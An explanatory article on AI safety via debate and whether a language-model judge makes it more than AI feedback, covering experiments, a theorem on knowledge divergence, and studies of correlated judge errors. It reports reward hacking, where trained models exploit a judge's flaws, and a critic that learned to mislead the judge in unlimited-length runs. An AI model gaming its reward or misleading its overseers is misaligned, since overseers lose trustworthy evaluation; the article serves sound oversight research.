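# Whether debate judged by a language model adds anything over AI feedback

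## Debate, AI feedback and the judge they share

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems in which two models argue before a judge about whether an answer is right, and each earns a reward for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided, with a person as the judge. In recent training runs, the judge is another language model. This makes debate very similar to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a technique AI companies already use, in which one model grades another's answers and the grade serves as the reward. It is disputed whether the arguing still adds anything when a model is the judge, and most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 to 2026.

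### From human feedback to AI feedback

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model can predict the next word well and still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. Developers correct this in post-training, and for years their main tool was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers that people wrote. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores one point higher than B, the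 person picks A about 73% of the time. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model used in this last stage only approximates what people want, and a model that trains hard against it can drift towards answers that score well without being good. Developers limit this drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better is called reward hacking, and it is central to much of the argument about debate.

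AI feedback keeps this pipeline but uses a model instead of people to compare the answers. Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes how the company trained a fairly harmless assistant without any human labels for harms. People supplied only a short list of principles, the constitution. Lambert explains the reinforcement learning half of the method in *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on post-training. A feedback model read a prompt, some of the principles and two candidate answers, and picked the answer that fitted the principles better.

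A year later, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback on summarising, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found that they performed about equally well. It also found that asking an off-the-shelf language model for the reward directly during training worked better than fitting a reward model to the AI's comparisons. The debate experiments mostly use this direct method, in which a model reads something and its verdict is the reward.

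According to Lambert, people argued at first about whether AI feedback worked, and it then became the default, although the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. A newer form gives the grader a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt or kind of task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The DeepSeek-V4 report also describes a model grader for tasks that are hard to verify. The survey adds that companies often document these practices only partly, so outsiders don't know their full extent.

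Some tasks, such as competition mathematics and code that comes with tests, do not need a judge, because a program can compare the model's answer with the ground truth (the known correct answer) and assign the reward. Researchers who study debate use such tasks to measure how often a judge is right. They normally withhold the ground truth from training, let the judge supply the reward, and then check the judge's decisions against the ground truth.

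### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A person reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and the agents learn by self-play, as programs for chess and Go do.

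"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never needs a list of everything relevant to the two destinations, because the agents follow a single line of objection and reply until they reach a statement the judge can assess. An agent that abandons its line to try a different destination loses.

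The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an agent's best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They support their optimism with an argument from complexity theory about how hard a question a limited judge can settle with the help of two strong debaters.

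Debate is proposed as a training method, so the system need not argue with itself before it replies to a user. Irving and colleagues note that when the system is in use, it can stop once the agents have given their answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton do the same in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about a Google DeepMind paper of the same title, where they keep the first answer and discard everything after it. They therefore accept that the opponent may lie, and they liken it to a highly motivated attorney who attacks the solution whether or not it contains a flaw. They care about whether the answers that survive these attacks in training are correct and well-intentioned.

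In a separate line of research called "multi-agent debate", several copies of a model discuss a question in rounds and then usually take a majority vote, with the aim of answering that question more accurately. Typically there is no judge, and no model is trained on the outcome. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish this work from debate before a judge for this reason. The best-known negative result about multi-agent debate, that it does no better on reasoning problems than a plain vote among the same number of responses, is therefore not evidence against the 2018 proposal.

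### One problem, four set-ups

In most recent experiments the two players have different jobs. A proposer gives an answer, usually with its reasoning written out, and a critic tells the judge what is wrong with it. Any speech after the critic's first one is a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues arrange the set-ups as a ladder of AI-feedback graders, from a judge that sees only an answer up to a judge that reads a full exchange. A single problem can illustrate every rung. It comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind paper in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics.

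The problem gives three positive numbers x, y and z with

(x/y + y/z + z/x) + (y/x + z/y + x/z) = 8

and asks for the smallest possible value of the first bracket times the second.

The proposer called the brackets E and F. Since F = 8 − E, the product is E(8 − E), which peaks at E = 4 and falls as E moves away from 4, so the task is to find how far from 4 E can get. The ratios x/y, y/z and z/x add up to E and multiply to 1, so they are the roots of the cubic t³ − Et² + (8 − E)t − 1 = 0. All three roots must be real and positive. A cubic with three real roots has a derivative with real roots, which requires E² + 3E − 24 ≥ 0, or E ≥ (√105 − 3)/2, about 3.62. The proposer took 3.62 as the smallest value of E and got (11√105 − 81)/2, about 15.86, for the product.

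The mistake is in that last step. The condition on the derivative is necessary for three real roots but not sufficient. At E ≈ 3.62 the cubic has only one real root, so no choice of x, y and z produces that value. The smallest possible value of E is about 3.81, and the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97. The error is easy to miss because the algebra leading up to the bound is sound and the final number is off by less than one per cent.

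A **single grader** is plain AI feedback. The judge reads the question and the proposer's solution and decides whether the final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times and reward the proposer with the share of votes in its favour, r, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75. No other player receives a reward. A careful judge might notice the gap at 3.62 without help. But if it follows the algebra and accepts the conclusion, the proposer receives a high reward for a wrong answer, and training makes similar answers more likely.

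In **consultancy**, the proposer also gives a speech defending its answer, and nobody argues against it. The judge reads the question, the solution and the defence. In training, the proposer would again receive r. On this problem, the defence could focus on the derivative and make only true statements: real roots require the condition, and the bound follows from it. The judge would then have more reason to accept the solution but no more reason to check the faulty step. Consultancy differs little from the single grader, since a written-out solution already makes a case for its answer. Elasky and colleagues call the single grader "opening-only consultancy".

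Kenton and colleagues ran the problem with an answer plus one critique. The critic read the question and the solution, reasoned in private, and then wrote a critique of at most 100 words for the judge. It objected that the smallest value of E is unattainable because the cubic there has one real root instead of three. The judge then read the question, the solution and the critique. The proposer's reward is still r, and the critic receives 1 − r. If one vote in eight goes to the proposer, the proposer gets 0.125 and the critic 0.875. The rewards always add up to one, so the players have the same incentives as in a zero-sum game.

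The paper prints one of the judge's votes on this exchange. The judge checked the objection and found that the cubic could have three real roots at that point only if all three coincided. Since the roots multiply to 1, E would then equal 3, which it does not. The judge also tried to find the true minimum, but gave up after reaching an equation from which the right answer follows in a few lines. It still ruled against the proposer, because the critique had given it a specific claim that it could verify. This is a single transcript, which the paper chose as an example of an effective critique, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

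In **full debate with rebuttal**, the proposer also replies to the critique, and the judge reads the question, the solution, the critique and the reply. The reply earns the same r as the solution, and the critic still gets 1 − r. An honest proposer would concede on this problem, but conceding earns nothing, so the proposer might instead object that the critic has not offered a better minimum. A rebuttal is more useful when the critic is bluffing. In another of the paper's transcripts, the proposer had solved a problem correctly, and the critic urged the judge to scrutinise a derivative but named no mistake in it. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained its purpose. The judge, which the researchers had deliberately weakened, sided with the proposer.

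Experiments that share this outline can still differ in which roles are trained. Kenton and colleagues freeze the judge while the debaters train against it, and they make it a smaller model than the debaters to imitate a future in which the supervisor is the weaker party. Their critic is co-trained with the proposer. One model plays both roles under different prompts and learns from both, whereas a fixed critic follows its prompt without improving. The critic's incentives also differ. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, which involve no training, the critic may agree with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues' usual prompt also tells the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic receives its reward of 1 − r only when the judge votes against the proposer.

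Debate and AI feedback are clearly different methods when a person judges the debate. When a language model judges it, both methods have a model read some text and use its verdict as the reward. The only two differences are that the judge in a debate also reads a critique and a reply, and that the proposer trains against an opponent as well as the judge. Sceptics consider debate judged by a model a more elaborate form of AI feedback, because the reward still depends on one model's opinion and blind spots. Defenders reply that under a single grader, no player benefits from pointing out an error to the judge, such as that E cannot equal 3.62.

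## Why human judges gave way to model judges

In the 2018 proposal, a human judged the debate. Researchers who train models with debate replaced the human with a language model mainly because reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can give, and needs them almost immediately.

At each training step, the judge must finish a batch of debates before the model can learn from it and start the next. A run of 100 steps with 512 debates each, a size drawn from recent debate training runs, requires 51,200 verdicts. If a person needs ten minutes for each (an assumed figure), one run requires about 8,500 hours of reading, or more than four years of full-time work.

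In practice, people have needed close to ten minutes per verdict. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used over a thousand hours of annotators' time to collect 6,476 verdicts, or a little over nine minutes each. The transcripts in their main experiment were at most 900 words long. Annotators were paid $35 an hour, and at that rate the run above would cost about $300,000 in wages.

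A large AI company could afford that, but the delay is harder to fix. Khan and colleagues kept 21 judges after screening 30 recruits. A team that size would need about four hours to judge one step's debates, so 100 steps would take around ten weeks of eight-hour days, and the model could not learn between batches. Finishing a step in ten minutes would take 512 people reading at once. Model judges can work in parallel, and even with the eight votes per answer that Kenton and colleagues collect, the run needs only about 410,000 short calls to a model.

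People also remember what they have read. Training usually samples several attempts at the same problem, and someone who has judged one already knows a good deal about the next. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) count this among the obstacles to collecting verdicts on a large scale, since a judge should not know the answer beforehand. They let each participant judge only one question per story. Khan and colleagues followed a similar rule, which left 200 usable questions for their human judges, while their model judges could judge the same questions in every experiment.

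In the study by Michael and colleagues, 19 participants completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023, fewer than a single step of the run above includes. In most of those sessions people wrote the speeches as well as judging them, so the comparison overstates how slow judging alone would be.

Judges have much more to read when they evaluate AI agents, which may work on one task for hours. Kenton and colleagues note that a single attempt can reach millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and they consider fast human verdicts hopelessly impractical at that length. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Debate should reduce the reading, because the judge reads an exchange about the work instead of all of it. In Michael and colleagues' all-human debates, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the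 story on average. But a shorter transcript still takes minutes to judge, and the number of verdicts stays the same.

RLHF avoids the same difficulty by using a reward model, so even with "human feedback" a person rarely judges outputs during the training loop. A model judge that developers only prompt is one step further removed from human judgment, because nobody has trained it on human verdicts about debates.

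### The same format before people and models

Michael and colleagues tested whether debate helps a person who knows less than the debaters. They took hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories and gave two answers to each, only one of them correct. Two debaters had read the story and could quote short passages from it. The judge saw only their arguments and the quotes. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team.

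The judges picked the right answer in 84% of these debates and in 74% of consultancies, where the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), and it disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at defending a wrong answer, so an opponent had less to expose.

Khan and colleagues kept the hidden story, used stronger models for all the debaters, and tested debate with both human and model judges. Each debate had three rounds. A tool checked every quotation against the story and marked it verified only if the words matched. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers sampled 16 versions of each speech and kept the one that another model, standing in for the judge, found most convincing. The table shows how often each kind of judge chose the right answer.

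| Judge | Question and two answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate added 28 points for both kinds of judge, although the 60% for people comes from a separate batch of questions and the match is partly luck. People were more accurate in every column. The gap is widest in consultancy, where the model judge did little better than chance. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a late-2024 talk by one of the New York University researchers, attributes this to the model judge believing the consultant about 90% of the time. If a consultant is wrong half the time, a judge that always agrees with it scores exactly 50%.

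The researchers also varied how strongly they selected for persuasive speeches. As the debaters became more persuasive, the model judge became more accurate, because the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew. With consultants, more persuasive speeches made the judge less accurate. The experiment selected among finished speeches and involved no training, but the result is an early sign that pressure to win can help when it applies to both sides.

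The 28 points are a gain over a judge who had never seen the story and, without a debate, could do little but guess. A single grader in training reads the proposer's whole solution, so the 28 points should not be read as the gain over plain AI feedback. Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debates in which a GPT-4 judge had the same information and ability as the debaters. On nine of ten benchmarks, the judge was less accurate than a single model with ordinary prompting. Claude 2, a weaker judge, also gained nothing from hearing GPT-4 debaters. The researchers suspected that models of that period were too poor at weighing arguments, and they thought training and harder questions might change the result. Their main finding therefore supports debate as a way to give a judge information it lacks, but it doesn't show whether debate helps a judge who already has all the information.

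### The work left to people

When a model judges, people set up and check the system instead of giving verdicts themselves. Kenton and colleagues describe the human role as designing the rules of the debate, auditing the results and revising the protocol.

The rules need testing because a model judge may not follow them. Khan and colleagues wanted their judge to discount any quotation that the tool had not verified. To check whether it did, they altered finished transcripts so that one side's verified quotes appeared as unverified. Under the first version of the judge's instructions, this barely changed its accuracy, so the judge was ignoring the labels. When they repeated the test with rewritten instructions, accuracy rose when the wrong side's quotes lost their verification and fell when the right side's did. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques after preliminary runs without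 a limit, in which the critic learned to mislead the judge and accuracy collapsed.

People can audit a sample of a model judge's verdicts even when they don't have time to judge every debate. Checking one verdict in a hundred from the run above means reading 512 debates, which would take about 85 hours, again assuming ten minutes each. A random sample of that size can estimate the judge's error rate to within a few percentage points if the auditors are right. But Khan and colleagues' human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, so when an auditor and a model judge disagree, either could be wrong. An audit at the end of a run also comes too late to correct the rewards used to train the model.

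People can have a more direct influence by supplying verdicts for the judge to learn from. In 2023, Michael and colleagues proposed that skilled people judge debates on many subjects, that developers train a model judge on those verdicts, and that the debaters then train against that judge. People would keep judging new debates as the debaters improved, to limit reward hacking. Michael and colleagues also argued that human verdicts may be better training data than the known right answers, because a judge trained on right answers may learn to rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate. The debaters would then learn little from its verdicts.

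Khan and colleagues tried a small version, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. Training it to give only the right answer raised it to about the level of Claude 2.1, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning as well made it worse. Because the labels were the right answers, the experiment does not show how well a judge learns from human verdicts alone.

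### What changes when the person leaves

The original argument for debate was about human judges. Irving and colleagues claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but whether that holds depends on what the judge finds convincing. Evidence that debate works with human judges therefore does not automatically carry over to models. Khan and colleagues found a hint that the two kinds of judge differ when they showed people debates between weaker models. Model judges had rated one of these debaters as much more persuasive than the other, yet human judges did about equally well with both.

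Human judges also apply their own standards. This hardly matters for a competition mathematics problem, because the answer is right or wrong whoever judges it. It matters more for a question like whether to visit Alaska or Bali, where a good answer depends on what the traveller cares about. With a model judge, human preferences affect the reward only through the instructions, the judge's earlier training and whatever the auditors catch. If the judge consistently misreads those preferences in the same way, training will push the proposer towards the misreading.

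Besides being cheaper, a frontier model may be the most accurate judge available on work that few people can follow, where human verdicts might mostly add noise. Khan and colleagues found that people judged more accurately than models (88% against 76%), but those models are now nearly three years old. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, which is about as old, held that models were not yet very good at judging, and that debate would need many people in the loop and investment on the scale of RLHF. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found instead that model judges prompted with human-like personas assessed disputed claims more accurately than people did. Kenton and colleagues expect each generation of models to supply rewards for training the next.

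Human judges make avoidable mistakes too. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the debates their judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Skill varied a lot, and the two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them.

A more worrying weakness of human judges is deference to the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 participants answered questions outside their expertise, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and could discuss each question with the model. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments gave no overall advantage, although it did improve accuracy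 where the model was wrong. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

The reading experiments largely avoided this problem. In 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began within five points of 50/50 between the two answers. A judge in proposer-critic training knows from the start which answer the model has proposed, which is much closer to the situation that Recchia and colleagues studied. A human judge who expects the proposer to be right may approve the rare wrong answers that the critic is there to catch.

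Model judges have related faults. The ones Khan and colleagues used favoured longer arguments, sometimes accepted quotes that their instructions told them to distrust, and could change their verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. They were also overconfident, whereas people judging the same debates were underconfident. A person can't judge the same debate a second time as if they had never read it, but a developer can run a model judge on both orders and average the verdicts, as Khan and colleagues did, or cap the length of the speeches and measure what changes.

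## First position: it is AI feedback with extra steps

Sceptics ask where an improvement in the reward could come from if a model still awards it. Their case at its strongest has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In both methods, the reward is the verdict of one fixed model. Debate changes what that model reads, but not its weaknesses.
2. The proposer and the critic are often the same model under two prompts, and the judge is often a smaller relative from the same developer.
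3. Such a critic can tell the judge nothing that a good grader could not have worked out from the question and the answer.
4. So the extra speeches do at most what a better prompt would do, such as an instruction to look for mistakes before deciding.

The claims about who plays which role are largely accurate. Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both proposer and critic, with a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings, all with debaters and a judge from the same developer. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. Defenders of debate also accept that a fixed judge is a weakness. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will learn to exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They think an opponent can prevent it,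 but sceptics doubt this.

If the judge is weaker than the critic, the critic may well notice things the judge would have missed. A sceptic can reply that the developer should then make the stronger model the grader and drop the debate. The usual reason not to is that the developer may trust the older, weaker model more, having checked it more thoroughly than the one in training. But a trusted judge only helps if it can tell a sound critique from a persuasive bad one, and sceptics see no reason to assume that it can.

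### A scaffolded grader

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study of human judges and is sympathetic to debate, has made a narrower version of this complaint about the experiments of Elasky and colleagues. In those experiments, the critic first decides whether it agrees with the proposer and then argues for that view. Michael objected that this was not adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". A scaffold is the code and prompts that lead a model through several steps before its final output, so on this reading the critic is the grader's first step.

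Michael wanted tests of adversarial debate, with reinforcement learning through self-play, and was not dismissing debate in general. He thought that without such tests, researchers were only trying out scaffolds. The researchers agreed that their format was not adversarial and said they planned to train models with both zero-sum and partly cooperative rewards.

His distinction matters less for a single verdict than it may seem. A judge reads only the text, so the same critique will get the same verdict whether the critic is cooperative or hostile. Rewarding the critic for winning can make a difference only by changing what the critic writes or what the proposer learns to write in anticipation. Experiments without training therefore can't settle whether an opponent adds more than a scaffold would.

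### Young's theorem

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) puts the sceptical argument in mathematical terms. It gives a formula for how much two debating models can gain over the better one working alone, based on how much their knowledge differs.

Young treats every possible output as a point in a space with many dimensions, much as language models represent text internally. Each model can reach only some directions in this space, and these form its subspace, which represents what the model knows. Another direction, w, represents quality, and an output scores higher the further it lies along w. Since w has length 1, the best possible score is 1.

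Under plain AI feedback, model A learns to produce the best output within its own subspace. The score of that output, K, is the length of w's projection onto the subspace. K is 1 if w lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if w is perpendicular to it, in which case the model can produce nothing of value.

Young then compares the subspaces of models A and B using principal angles, a standard tool from linear algebra. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in A's subspace and any direction in B's. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until no dimensions are left. The subspaces are identical if every angle is zero and perpendicular if every angle is 90 degrees.

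Wherever an angle θ is greater than zero, B has a direction v that A can only partly reproduce with its own nearest direction, u. Removing A's part and rescaling the rest to length 1 gives a direction that only B contributes:

ṽ = (v − cos θ · u) / sin θ

The private information value, η, measures how much of w lies along these private directions. It is the square root of the sum of the squared components of w along them. B may know many things that A doesn't, but η is still 0 if none of them affects the score.

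Young then assumes that two debaters who play as well as possible reach the best output in their combined space. Because the private directions are perpendicular to A's subspace, Pythagoras's theorem gives the pooled score as √(K² + η²). If A is the better model, the debate advantage is

Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

Suppose A alone scores K = 0.8. With η = 0, the advantage is √0.64 − 0.8 = 0. With η = 0.1, it is √0.65 − 0.8, or about 0.006, which would hardly justify running a second model. With η = 0.6, it is √1 − 0.8 = 0.2, the most that debate could add here, since no score can exceed 1. The private information is six times as large as in the previous case, but the advantage is about 32 times as large, because the formula is close to η²/(2K) for small η. The advantage approaches η itself only when η is much larger than K, which means that even the better debater is poor at the task on its own.

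The sceptics' conclusion follows from the case η = 0, where two models have the same subspace. All the angles are then zero, neither model has private directions, and debate gains nothing over AI feedback. Young assumes that models trained on the same data end up with the same subspace, and so calls this result same-corpus equivalence. Two copies of one model have exactly the same subspace. Irving and colleagues had suggested using the same weights for both agents because it makes them equally capable, but Young argues that this choice removes debate's advantage.

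Young also uses the result to describe AI feedback as debate of depth one, since a model that checks its own output against a list of principles holds a single round of debate with itself. If both debaters know the same things, further rounds cannot raise their best possible score. Young expects models fine-tuned from a common base to have few useful private directions, so a short debate should be enough.

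### When the incentive to win is too strong

Even when the debaters know different things, they may fail to combine what they know. Young shows this with a small game in which each model either contributes its best information to a joint answer or argues strategically for its own position. Both models receive the score of the final output, and a model that argues strategically also receives a bonus, λ, which represents the reward for winning.

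Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output scores 1 if both models contribute, 0.8 if both argue strategically, and 0.3 if only one contributes. Each model receives this score, plus λ if it argues. Model A moves first. If A contributes, B receives 1 for contributing and 0.3 + λ for arguing, so B contributes as long as λ is below 0.7. If A argues, B does better to argue as well. For λ below 0.7, A therefore receives 1 for contributing and 0.8 + λ for arguing, so it contributes only if λ is below 0.2. At λ = 0.3, B would contribute if A did, but A argues, so B does too and the output scores 0.8.

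The threshold is the gap between the best joint score and the score without cooperation. Above it, debate loses all of its advantage, although in this game it scores no lower than it would without cooperation. Young points out that the same competitive incentives make debate useful for oversight. Together with Michael's objection, this creates a problem for designers, because a cooperative critic resembles a step in a grader, while a strongly competitive one may withhold what it knows.

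However, the game is only loosely related to current experiments. Its players share an interest in a good output, whereas in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the critic gains exactly what the proposer loses. Their critic also only needs to show the judge that an existing solution to a mathematics problem fails, not help build a better one.

### What the theorem leaves out

Young's formula depends on three strong assumptions, one of which is that quality corresponds to a single direction, so that scores are linear. Real criteria often have thresholds and conditions. For example, a helpful but dangerous answer does not earn partial credit in proportion to its helpfulness. Young acknowledges this and defends the assumption as a local approximation, which is reasonable when the outputs being compared are similar.

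Another assumption is that the debaters find the best possible strategies and reach the pooled optimum. Trained models may not, so Δ is an upper limit on what debate can add within the formal model. This limit comes from assuming that debate pools the two models' knowledge completely and using the geometry to measure how much there is to pool, not from the rules of any particular debate. The assumption does little to weaken the sceptics' case, since a gain that is zero under perfect play is unlikely to appear under worse play.

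The assumption about the judge is much more damaging to their case. In the theorem, the judge applies the true score without error. Young notes that real judges are imperfect, but regards noise in their verdicts as irrelevant when the debaters share the same knowledge, because debate and AI feedback then reach the same result anyway. That holds only if the judge's errors affect both methods equally. Defenders of debate claim that they don't, because a critic's objection can stop the judge from making an error it would have made alone.

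Suppose both debaters can produce any output, so K = 1 and η = 0, and the formula gives debate no advantage. Now suppose the judge scores outputs along a direction 30 degrees away from w, instead of along w itself. Training against this judge leads to outputs that point in the judge's direction, and their true score is cos 30°, or about 0.866. If critiques reduced the angle to 10 degrees, the true score would be about 0.985, so debate would gain about 0.12 with no difference in knowledge between the debaters. These angles are invented, and critiques could just as well increase the judge's error, but Young's formula has no term for either effect.

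In the training experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer and critic share all their weights, which is close to the case where the theorem predicts no gain. Debate still did better than a single grader. This result is compatible with the theorem, and it suggests that the gain came from something the theorem excludes, most likely judge error.

A similar gap appears in a theorem about multi-agent debate, which ends in a vote instead of a judge's verdict. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model each agent's belief as a tally of answers, to which the agent adds its peers' answers every round. If all the agents give the right answer 60% of the time, then on average 60% of the answers each one receives are right, and its expected belief in the right answer stays at 60%, which makes the process a martingale. Individual agents may move towards or away from the right answer, but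 discussion brings no improvement on average.

The agents in this model count answers and never assess reasons. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for an agent's private critique of what it has read. If training makes that critique favour the truth, beliefs drift towards the right answer and the martingale result no longer holds. Neither the martingale theorem nor Young's allows that reading an argument might help a model notice a mistake, which is the main thing debate is supposed to do.

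### Do related models make the same mistakes?

The sceptics have another argument that allows for judge error. If the critic tends to miss the same mistakes as the judge, it won't point out the ones the judge needs help finding. Several studies bear on how often this happens by measuring how similar models' errors are.

Accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to correct for this. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by including the models'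 confidence in each option.

They then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

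Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Young cites this work as support, reasoning that models with converging knowledge gain less from debating each other. But the study measured answers to multiple-choice questions, not the angles between internal representations. It also did not establish that similarity makes judges lenient, and it left debate to future research.

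Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached similar conclusions with more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same developer agreed more, as did more accurate models. When one model's answers served as the answer key for others, it overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct, and it often overrated related models most. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. A weak judge in debate training could make both kinds of error.

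The newest results come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested three recent frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers estimate that the three verdicts provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different developers made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models.

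A difference in ability helped more. The correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07. This is mildly encouraging for debates in which the judge is weaker than the debaters. But the correlation is low partly because the judges' error rates differ. If one judge is wrong about a tenth of the time and another about a third, most of the weaker judge's errors must occur where the stronger one is right, and the correlation can't rise much above 0.5.

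*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap between judges' errors. It compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking the work of AI agents against lists of criteria. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some models were strict and others permissive, and GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, it would be about 42% for judges as accurate and as correlated as those of Hossain and colleagues. The difference may come from the task, since choosing between two short responses gives judges less room to differ than checking a long piece of work against many criteria.

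A critic still helps when its errors correlate with the judge's, but it helps less. Suppose a judge alone accepts 20% of wrong answers, a critic also misses 20%, and the judge rejects an answer whenever the critic finds a real mistake. If their errors were independent, only 4% of wrong answers would get past both. With a correlation of 0.56, about 13% would. The critic would prevent roughly seven of every 20 mistaken approvals, compared with 16 for an independent critic. Debate would add nothing over AI feedback only if the critic missed every mistake that the judge missed.

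Even identical weights don't guarantee similar errors. Hossain and colleagues ran each of five small models under two different judging prompts. On one dataset, the same model under two prompts made less similar errors than two different models did, but on a second dataset the opposite was true. These models were right only about 63% of the time, so many of their errors may have been close to random, and a frontier model might be more consistent.

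Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software and documentation and had models review them. Of the errors found by either of two fresh reviews by the same model, 52.2% were found by both, so nearly half were found by only one, despite the identical weights. The overlap between reviews by different models was 37–46%. This is a small study by one author, and its records don't include the raw outputs of the same-model reviews, so the figures are only suggestive.

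A sceptic can accept all this and propose running the single grader several times instead of adding a critic. Kenton and colleagues already average eight votes in both methods. But averaging doesn't let one run use what another has found. If only one of the eight runs detects the mistake, the wrong answer still earns a reward of 0.875.

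## Second position: an opponent exposes errors a single grader misses

A critic needs to notice a mistake only once, because the judge then sees the objection every time it votes. Defenders of debate can grant that the judge might have worked out the objection alone, since their argument is about whether it would have done so in the time it had. Checking a flaw that somebody has pointed out usually takes far less work than finding it.

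*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first model traces the function to a library call and cites the library's documentation to show that the call is correct. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one in the documentation. The judge now has to look up one version number instead of reading the whole change.

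The stronger model searches for errors and the weaker one only checks its objections. A developer can therefore keep a trusted older model as the judge and still benefit from the new model's ability. According to Elasky and colleagues, this requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that verifies the critic's objections rather than just summarising them.

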